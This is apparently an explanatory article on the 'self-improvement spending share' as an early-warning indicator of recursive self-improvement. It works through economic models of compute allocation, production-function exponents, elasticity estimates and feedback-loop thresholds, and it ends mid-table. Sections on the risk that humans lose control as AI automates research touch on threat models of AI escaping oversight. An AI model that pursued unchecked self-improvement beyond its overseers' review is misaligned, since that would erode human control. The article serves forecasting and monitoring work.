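# Self-improvement spending share as an early warning of recursive self-improvement

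## What the spending share measures and why a rise might be a warning

AI companies divide their computing power and money between serving customers and improving their own models. The self-improvement spending share refers to three ratios that measure how much goes into improvement. Several authors expect these ratios to rise once AI systems do much of the research behind new AI systems. Some propose tracking them as an early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then make further improvements.

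Outsiders have few better indicators than the spending share. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, notes that the automation of AI research is very hard to measure directly, so forecasters have had to rely on proxies such as computing power. AI companies have more evidence internally but release little of it. METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

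### What an AI company does with its computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. It can be measured in hours of work by specialised chips or in the money those hours cost. The most familiar kind is serving compute, which is used to answer customers' requests, such as questions to a chatbot. Answering each request requires running a finished model, which engineers call inference.

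Research compute is what the company spends on making its models better. Part of it goes to the final training run, the single large run that produces a released model. Much of it is spent earlier. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that models produce for other models), and whole models that the company never releases. Some of the experiments, which Epoch AI calls derisking runs, are rehearsals for the final run. At the companies Denain and Wu examined, the final run took less than half of the spending.

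Companies also run finished models for their own use, which is called internal inference. For example, a company's researchers may keep hundreds of coding agents running, each a model that carries out a programming task over many steps with little help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts internal inference separately from training, experiments, evaluation and outside deployment, because a shift towards it could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. Internal inference and outside deployment may use the same model on the same kind of chip, but the answers go to the company's own research in the first case and to customers in the second.

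The lines between these uses are less clear than their names make them sound. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, wrote a mock disclosure for an AI company that needed separate entries for safeguard classifiers, research that does not raise capabilities, and idle chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition of capability-improving work that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that companies could not evade by relabelling projects. The simplest definition that passes their tests counts everything an AI company does. Their own is narrower but deliberately errs towards counting too much.

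The total is also uncertain. Customers can use some companies' models through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* leaves open whether the chips running those models there belong in the developer's total. The developer earns money from these chips but may not be able to switch them to research.

### Recursive self-improvement and the software feedback loop

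The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" in current usage means only that the process feeds back into itself. In the account in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI participation in research does not by itself show that improvements are building on each other in this way.

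Other definitions of recursive self-improvement are stricter. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires gains to continue across a sequence of systems, with each system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. A company where AI does half the research might meet a loose definition but would fall well short of Anthropic's, so anyone who announces a warning has to say which definition they are using.

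The software feedback loop is recursive self-improvement through better algorithms and data, without more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish it from two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. New chip factories take years to build, while the software loop mainly has to wait for the next model to finish training, which they estimate takes about three months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which AI systems become far more capable within months on a fixed amount of computing power, and recommends monitoring for early signs. Much of the interest in the spending share comes from this case, because the number of chips would stay the same but the way the company divides them might change.

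An organisation that puts ever more into improving its own AI worries people who fear that humans will stop directing AI, because each round of improvement could leave people doing less of the work and understanding less of it. Chan and colleagues describe how automated researchers could produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review while companies employ fewer people able to review them. Anthropic itself says full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

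### Three ratios that can disagree

The research share of compute is research compute divided by all the compute the company uses. It can be measured in chip-hours or money, though neither exactly matches the share of calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training.

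The capital share of research spending has a different denominator. Chan and colleagues divide the cost of research compute by everything the company spends on research, including pay. Economists use "capital" to mean equipment, as opposed to labour. This ratio is worth watching because if AI systems take over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute. The data are not always available. Epoch AI sorts companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

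The last measure is the AI-led share of research compute, the part that goes to work AI systems direct or carry out themselves. Measuring it requires a judgement about who is leading the work. Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the upper levels by analogy with self-driving cars. At level four, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, and at level five nobody needs to step in. The share of tasks AI leads can differ widely from its share of compute. One training experiment can use more chip-hours than a thousand small code repairs, so a company could have AI leading most of its tasks but only a small part of its research compute, or the reverse.

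Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should see both what share of AI research is done by AI and how companies allocate their compute. A hypothetical company shows why one figure alone would not be enough.

| Invented company | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving compute | $40m | $110m |
| Research compute | $60m | $90m |
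| AI-led part of research compute | $6m | $27m |
| Research pay and other research costs | $20m | $30m |
| **Research share of compute** | 60% | 45% |
| **Capital share of research spending** | 75% | 75% |
| **AI-led share of research compute** | 10% | 30% |

In the second year, the company's product has become popular, and the compute used to serve it has nearly tripled. Research spending has grown by half, with pay and chips rising in proportion. AI now leads more than four times as much research by value as it did the year before. But someone who saw only research's share of compute, which has fallen, would conclude that the company was turning away from self-improvement.

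The research share of compute can also rise without any change in how the company does research. Suppose that in the second year customers leave, serving compute drops to $15m and research compute stays at $60m. The share then jumps from 60% to 80%. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with outside inference, which helps distinguish automation from business growth, but they warn that market conditions and investors' demands could shift that balance.

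### From better AI researchers to a rising share

The argument for treating a rise as a warning is a series of steps, each depending on the one before, and the first is that AI gets better at research. Authors usually express this as uplift, the number of times more productive AI makes human researchers. This step could fail if models that score well on tests help much less in a working laboratory, where goals are vague and projects run for months.

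If AI is really helping with research, a unit of research compute should yield more improvement than before. Good researchers waste fewer experiments. Compute can also now supply research labour directly, because an hour on a chip can run an agent that writes the code for an experiment and studies the results. Anthropic says that carrying out such work now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. But a shortage of experiments could waste much of this extra labour. Forethought models software progress as the product of cognitive labour and compute for experiments. For the same reason, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* cautions that making research labour five times faster need not make AI progress five times faster.

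A higher yield gives the company a reason to move resources towards research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) expects a company whose researchers gain from AI to have a strong incentive to scale up research compute in proportion. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company concentrates its compute on research automation. But a model that is better at research is probably a better product too. If the return on serving customers rises as fast as the return on research, the company has no reason to change the split between them. It also may not be free to change the split if its chips are in a partner's cloud. Comparing the two returns requires formal models.

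The spending share could rise while the public still sees the old model, because a company has to pay for research before it gets the results, and then has to train, test and release a model before anyone outside can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of the loop, in which a gain in capability raises research productivity only after passing through the whole development process, and some of the gain is lost on the way. The early warning fails if the company reports its spending late or keeps it secret, or if research becomes so efficient that the company gets more done with the same chips and never needs to raise the share.

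### Early, late and mistaken warnings

Economists call a measure a leading indicator if it moves before the event it warns of, a coincident indicator if it moves at the same time, and a lagging indicator if it moves afterwards. Building permits tend to fall before a recession, industrial output falls during it, and unemployment often keeps rising after it ends. Whether the spending share is a leading indicator depends on the event. A rise might come after AI has taken over much of the research, at about the same time as progress inside the company speeds up, and some months before the public can use the resulting model. That would be late for someone who wants time to decide whether AI should take over the research at all, but it might be early for someone preparing for the next release.

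How often the figures appear also matters, because a company that takes three months to train a model could go through four generations between one set of annual accounts and the next. Chan and colleagues describe many of the metrics they propose as lagging, because these metrics measure automation that has already happened. They warn that by the time the numbers look worrying, there may be less time left to intervene.

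A false alarm is a rise in the share without the event. Chan and colleagues name several things that could raise the capital share of research spending without more automation, including bigger training runs, a change in chip prices and waste. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has begun to speed up a company's research, and that the share rises in 80% of years when it has. If the share also rises in 40% of years when AI has not sped up research, seeing a rise should move the observer only from 10% to about 18%. If it rises in just 10% of those years, seeing a rise should move the observer to about 47%. To be a useful warning, the share has to rise much more often with automation than without it, which is a hard condition to meet in an industry that is expanding its research for many reasons at once.

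A missed alarm occurs when recursive self-improvement happens without a rise in the spending share. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, so the right level depends on which mistake is worse. Some cases would be missed at almost any threshold. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that has automated nearly all of its research but still has to wait for people to do one task, such as choosing a research direction. The metrics would show heavy automation while progress stayed ordinary. If AI then learned to do that task too, progress would speed up sharply, but the metrics would barely change.

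## Economic models of how a company divides its spending once AI does research

As a company's AI improves, the best way to divide its compute between research and customers depends partly on how people and chips combine to produce research progress. Economists describe this relationship with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

### Labour, compute and progress

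The simplest production functions for AI research have two inputs: research labour, which produces ideas and the code to test them, and research compute, which runs the tests. Tadepalli notes that each input limits the usefulness of the other, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be nothing worth running.

Ryan Greenblatt set out one such function in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

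progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Progress" here is the rate at which the company improves its algorithms at a given moment, ignoring the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. If both inputs quadruple, progress is four times as fast, which economists call constant returns to scale. If only labour quadruples, progress is a little over twice as fast (4^0.55 is about 2.14), because the extra ideas have to share the same chips. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input is raised to a fixed power and the results are multiplied.

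The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Quadrupling labour would make progress 2.6 times as fast if labour's exponent were 0.7, but only 1.5 times as fast if it were 0.3. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. In a note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) guesses that a company's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's central exponent gives almost exactly the same answer, though both are guesses.

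Faster research on algorithms also speeds up only part of AI progress. Greenblatt credits about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs. On that basis, making labour four times as fast would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of AI progress would take labour about 5.3 times as fast.

Another way to estimate the exponents is to look at how companies divide their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result: a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. If the last dollar spent on chips brought more progress than the last dollar spent on staff, the company would gain by moving money from staff to chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, the two returns are equal when the company spends 45% of its research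 budget on compute and 55% on staff.

The same rule can be used to estimate exponents from companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would put labour's exponent nearer 0.33 than 0.55. They add that even when companies fail to minimise costs, their spending reflects what they believe each input is worth. So a rise in the capital share of research spending may be evidence of what managers believe, and managers know much more than outsiders do but can be wrong.

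### Why research compute should rise with uplift

In Greenblatt's formula, K is the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of a fixed research staff. He calls this serial labour acceleration, and it treats everyone at the company as working K times faster at everything, from coding to meetings. Having K times as many people would be worth much less. Code output is an even worse guide, and METR's note suggests that researchers may produce code with no research value because they enjoy having AI write it. Anthropic's staff survey for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, suggested a productivity gain of about four times, but Greenblatt thought the serial acceleration was probably closer to 1.55 times.

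To find out how much compute the company should buy, assume that each unit of progress is worth a constant amount v, that compute has a constant price r, and that the number of researchers N doesn't change. If C is the amount of research compute, then

profit from research = v × (K × N)^0.55 × C^0.45 − r × C − pay

The company should keep buying compute until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Differentiating with respect to C shows where that happens:

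0.45 × v × (K × N / C)^0.55 = r

Since v and r are constant, the ratio of effective labour to compute, K × N / C, must be constant too. If K quadruples, C must quadruple to restore the ratio. In general, research compute rises in proportion to K.

The same answer holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, not just one with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, because the value of one more unit of compute then depends only on the amount of labour per unit of compute. Tadepalli uses the model to question how much of Anthropic's acceleration METR should have credited to AI, and he can therefore say that his main result does not depend on Greenblatt's particular equation.

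When K is 4, uplift alone makes progress 2.14 times faster, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.87, making progress four times faster overall. In proportional terms, nearly half of the speed-up comes from chips the company would not have bought without the uplift.

### One uplift, three different shares

A hypothetical company spends 45 units of money on research compute, 55 on research staff and 55 on serving customers. When AI makes its researchers four times as productive, the company raises its research compute spending to 180 and keeps its research staff spending at 55. Its spending on serving depends on its customers, so the table shows three possibilities.

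| | Before uplift | Serving grows 2× | Serving grows 4× | Serving grows 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Research compute | 45 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Serving compute | 55 | 110 | 220 | 440 |
| **Capital share of research spending** | 45% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| **Research share of compute** | 45% | 62% | 45% | 29% |

The research share of compute depends on whether research grows faster than sales, so the same uplift, with the same response from the research side of the company, can raise the share, leave it unchanged or cut it by a third. An outsider who saw the share fall to 29% could not tell that research had become four times faster.

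AI companies' spending does grow on this scale. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. When total spending grows this fast, research's share of it can rise or fall a lot even if research spending grows only modestly faster or slower than spending on serving.

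The capital share looks like the better warning here, since it rises from 45% to 77% whatever customers do. The size of the rise depends on the exponents. The share would go from 30% to 63% at a company that began with 30 units of compute and 70 of staff (exponents of 0.3 and 0.7), and from 70% to 90% at one that began with 70 of compute and 30 of staff (exponents of 0.7 and 0.3). With Greenblatt's own uplift estimate of 1.55, the invented company's share would rise only from 45% to 56%.

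The jump also depends on the payroll staying at 55. Each researcher now produces four times as much, so rival companies should be willing to pay more for them. If salaries quadrupled, the company would spend 220 on staff and 180 on compute, and its capital share would return to 45% even though it was still making progress four times as fast.

The capital share would rise more lastingly if AI took over tasks instead of helping people with them. Agents run on compute, which the example has so far treated as free. Suppose AI does a fraction s of the labour and every task carries a fixed weight in the formula. A company that minimises costs would spend 45% of its research budget on experiments, 55% × s on internal inference and the rest on people. Its capital share would be about 73% if AI did half the labour and 95% if it did nine-tenths. Higher salaries couldn't reverse this, because there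 would be fewer tasks left to pay people for. This is the strongest theoretical case for using the capital share as an early warning.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI, which gets more research work out of each unit of compute and shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. The company in the model allocates labour and compute across tasks to maximise its research output. But the paper leaves for future research how a company would divide its compute among research uses such as training, experiments and running AI researchers, and predicting the spending share requires knowing that division.

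### Changing the assumptions

Research compute rises by a factor of K only under the derivation's assumptions. The next table keeps K at 4 and changes one assumption at a time. It shows the speed of progress relative to the speed before the uplift.

| What changes | Spending on research compute | Capital share | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 77% | 4.0× |
| Compute gets 46% dearer each time the company doubles its use | 132 | 71% | 2.9× |
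| The research budget stays at 100 | 45 | 45% | 2.1× |
| The company moves slowly (position after one year) | 137 | 71% | 3.5× |
| Extra progress is worth less and less | 74 | 57% | 2.7× |

The price of compute is likely to rise if many companies want more at once, because chip factories and power supplies take years to expand. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, but each further shift means giving up more valuable business. With the price rise in the table, the company buys only twice as much research compute, rather than four times as much. Its research spending still nearly triples, partly because it pays more for each chip-hour. If compute for serving customers grew fourfold, research's share of compute would fall from 45% to 29%.

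The effect of a fixed budget depends on which budget is fixed. If the company has a fixed 100 units to spend on research, it could lay off researchers to buy more chips, or buy fewer chips to hire more researchers. But in a Cobb-Douglas function, uplift makes the last researcher and the last chip more valuable by the same factor, 2.14, so neither swap would increase progress. The capital share therefore stays at 45% while progress more than doubles, and gives no warning of the speedup.

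Suppose instead that the company has a fixed stock of chips, with 45 units for research and 55 for customers, and that the returns to both uses fall at the same rate as the company adds chips to them. If AI raises only the return on research, the company moves chips from customers until research has 77 of the 100 units. If AI also makes the last unit spent on customers 2.14 times as valuable, the split doesn't change. With a fixed stock of chips, the research share of compute therefore reflects fairly directly how the two returns compare. People who worry about a software feedback loop have this situation in mind, but a company whose compute spending quadruples every year is far from it.

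Companies reallocate spending slowly because they sign contracts for chips in advance and make promises to customers. In the table, the company closes 25% of the remaining gap every three months. Its research goes 2.14 times faster on the first day, before its spending has changed. The capital share then climbs to 59% after three months and 71% after a year, so an outsider watching the share would see the acceleration only after it had begun. But if a company expected the uplift and ordered chips beforehand, its spending would move first. Whether the share is a leading or a lagging indicator therefore depends partly on how well managers foresee what their own models will be able to do.

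In the last row, the value of progress grows only with its square root instead of staying constant per unit, so four times the progress is worth twice as much. The company then raises research compute by about 64%. In a race where the first company to reach some capability takes most of the market, extra speed may be worth more than in the basic example, and research compute could rise by more than K.

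### When AI labour gets cheap

Cobb-Douglas builds in a particular answer to how easily labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The general formula, which has Cobb-Douglas as a special case, keeps σ constant:

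effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cars and petrol, so having more of one makes the company want more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the company can largely replace one with the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1.

Labour may replace a good deal of compute, because careful researchers can choose better experiments, design them well and run them at a small scale. But somebody eventually has to test whether an idea works in a large model, and that test requires compute however carefully the researchers have thought about it.

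Suppose a company spends 45% of its research budget on experiments and 55% on labour, and agents then cut the price of research labour by 90%. If σ is 0.5, the company buys somewhat more labour but has too few experiments for its agents to work on, so it raises spending on experiments to 72% of the budget. If σ is 2, it lets agents do as much as possible and spends only 8% on experiments. If σ is 1, the split doesn't change.

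Spending therefore shifts towards experiments if the two inputs are complements and towards internal inference if they are substitutes. Both are spending on compute, so once agents do most of the labour, the capital share approaches 100% in either case. Neither the capital share nor the research share of compute can distinguish the two cases. Outsiders would need to see how research compute divides between experiments and internal inference, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much research spending goes to inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months, but that figure does not give the share itself. One would also expect a surge from almost nothing under either elasticity when agents first become good enough to use.

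The difference matters because σ limits how much cheap labour can speed up research when compute is fixed, and so affects whether a feedback loop can sustain itself. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an argument from Epoch AI, which borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing because it had no good estimate for AI research. With that value and the same starting split, multiplying labour by four makes research 1.9 times faster, compared with 2.1 times under Cobb-Douglas. Multiplying labour by 100 makes research 4.5 times faster, compared with 12.6 times. Adding still more labour could never make research more than about 6.4 times faster, whereas Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling.

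A manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI laboratories, and there is a serious objection to applying it to raw compute. In the thirteen years after 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a few thousand-fold. If compute and researchers were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should long ago have made extra chips nearly worthless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share has not shrunk.

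Someone who thinks the inputs are complements can answer that the relevant input is the number of experiments, not chip-hours. If useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, each one takes more compute as models grow. A company could then have far more compute but run hardly any more experiments. The main disagreement in the attempt to measure σ directly is whether research needs compute or near-frontier experiments.

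### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and pay websites. They used cloud providers' chip rental prices as the price of compute.

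Whitfill and Wu's method relies on companies keeping costs down. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity. They assumed AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so they treat all the labour in their data as human.

The first version of the model used raw compute and gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. That would make compute and labor strong substitutes. The second version replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. It also allowed for researchers learning about large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough,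 the company can run a thousand times as many.

This second version gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements, so more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

The result depends on what is counted as an input, and bad data alone does not explain the gap. Whitfill and Wu simulated the effect of possible errors in their data and got standard errors of about 0.66 and 0.42. At the usual 95% level, the first estimate is still above 1 and the second is still below it. Whitfill and Wu say the first version has better data. But adding training compute to the regression changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the first version were the right model.

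The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not observe. They assumed it was a third of each company's estimated training compute in every year, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, as they acknowledge. Once the regression controls for training compute, research compute has no independent variation left, so the estimate depends on how headcount moved with prices, which is very little evidence that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

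The ratio may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Some of the conflict is probably about what counts as "training", since the same run can be classified as training or as an experiment. The amounts also look far too small. The method implies that OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024 together, but the company spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion every year would not matter, because the method only uses changes, but an error that grew as chips got cheaper would bias both estimates.

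Another objection is that better algorithms let researchers get more out of each chip, so the true price of a unit of useful compute fell faster than the rental price. Correcting for this would lower the first estimate from 2.58 towards 1, but not below 1. It would not change the second estimate, because better algorithms make research compute and training compute equally more productive, so the effect cancels out.

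The method also assumes that companies could adjust their staff and chips freely. A company that cannot hire quickly enough will buy more compute per employee regardless of prices, and this would appear in the regression as substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that causation could run in more than one direction and that four companies over a few years are a small sample. They also treat all labour as alike. AI agents can work much faster than people, and data on human headcounts cannot show whether faster workers replace experiments better than more workers do.

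Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. It highlights the same unresolved question of whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs get bigger. If it does, companies will have to keep raising their research compute just to run the same number of useful experiments. That would increase the capital share even if AI contributed nothing to the rise, and would be a steady source of false alarms.

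Better evidence would probably have to come from experiments inside the companies, which *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI agents as the extra labour to keep the cost down. Their cheapest suggestion is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

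The survey could help determine the exponents but probably not σ. With the 45 to 55 split, doubling the researchers would make progress 1.38 times faster if σ were 0.5 and 1.51 times faster if it were 2, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the labour, progress would be 2.0 times faster in the first case and 4.8 times faster in the second. A company could test this larger increase by giving one team ten times as many agents while keeping its experiment budget fixed, though it could not hire ten times as many researchers for a trial.

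## Models of when a feedback loop sustains itself, and whether the share can show it

A company can use AI to do research faster without starting a feedback loop that keeps itself going. Better AI does more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But the company has already found the easiest improvements, so the next one takes longer to find. Once the company stops adding people and chips, progress keeps speeding up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

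### Returns to software research

In Forethought's March 2025 report on the software feedback loop, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance between these effects as a single number, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research up to now, and a simple measure of software quality is how many AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. If r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles software quality. If r is 2, it quadruples quality, and if r is 0.7, it multiplies quality by only 1.6.

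Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. Each time the software doubles in quality, the company has twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. With twice as many researchers doing this work,

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 × time for the last one = 2^−(1 − 1/r) × time for the last one

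The factor is about 1.35 when r is 0.7, 0.89 when r is 1.2 and 0.71 when r is 2. The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes a year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 |

The dividing line is an r of 1. Above that, the formula eventually gives absurd answers. If r stayed at 2, for example, software quality would become infinite after 41 months. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI object that the standard model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. So r is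 better evidence of whether progress would speed up at first than of how far it would go.

### Adding the spending share

If research effort is proportional to the research share of compute, s, then raising s from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the effort and halves each doubling time. With r at 0.7, the first three doublings take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months instead of 12, 16.2 and 21.7. With r at 1.2, they take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months instead of 12, 10.7 and 9.5.

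The company's speed doubles once, but each doubling still takes 1.35 or 0.89 times as long as the one before. The share affects every doubling equally, so it cancels out when one is compared with the next. The share s also can't exceed 1, so a company that starts at 30% can speed up its research by a factor of at most 3.3 this way.

A rising share can hide a weakening loop. If r is 0.7, a company could keep every doubling at 12 months by raising its research share from 30% to 40%, 54%, 73% and 98%. From outside, this would look like five years of steady progress and growing commitment to self-improvement. The sixth doubling would need a share of 132%, so progress would slow. A company with an r of 1.2 could make the same steady progress over those five years while cutting its research share from 30% to 19%.

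A company can therefore have a self-sustaining loop while spending only 10% of its compute on research, though the loop will start slowly, and spending 90% doesn't guarantee one. A high AI-led share of research compute doesn't guarantee one either, because AI leads all the research in every row of the table, including the row where progress slows.

A high capital share of research spending is closer to being a necessary condition for a self-sustaining loop, since the share approaches 100% as AI takes over the research. But it does so whether r is 0.7 or 2, so a high share isn't enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

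### How large r is

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, which makes r about 1, the model's dividing line. But they had to choose among several conflicting estimates of software growth. The next table shows the r each estimate implies if research effort grows threefold a year.

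| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10× (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Some of the spread in the estimates comes from counting different stages, but the two that cover all stages still differ by a factor of nearly three. The gap between small and large models also matters, because if many new algorithms help only in bigger training runs, part of past progress depended on adding chips and wouldn't continue with a fixed number of chips.

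Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide uncertainty. They got an r of about 0.96 using OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they assumed that software efficiency grew threefold. Both methods miss some outside research that helped the field. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies' own, in which case counting it would raise r.

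All of these figures may be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips, because better software gives a company more AI researchers but not more compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In a Cobb-Douglas function, only the remaining third of research effort then grows with the software, so they multiply r by one-third. That puts all of their estimates below 1, and the loop would need an r above 3 before this adjustment to sustain itself. If labour can replace experiments more easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, the reduction is smaller.

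A company that spends heavily on compute because it needs many experiments has a weaker software feedback loop than one that needs few, which is the reverse of how the capital share is usually read.

### The spending ratio that does matter

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

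r × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. Past trends suggest that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point increases research effort by 9%, the company gets about 0.6% more research effort and, with r at 1, a further improvement of about 0.6% in its algorithms. The next round adds about 0.3%, and the additions keep shrinking. To get the full 1% back, each index point would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

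The estimate of 9% per index point is rough. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely too high. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.55-fold gain would give less than 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent jump. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each point would correspond to a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency is really growing tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold is only about 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on which estimates one believes.

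The spending share helps determine the middle number, which is the response of research effort to capabilities. A more capable model improves only the research that AI does, so its effect is greater when AI is a larger part of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as the amount of internal inference multiplied by capabilities raised to a power γ (gamma). If the company minimises its costs, the response is γ multiplied by internal inference's share of research spending. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

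Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate how large that share would have to be, but their figures are enough to work it out:

| r | Share needed if γ is 0.3 | Share needed if γ is 0.15 |
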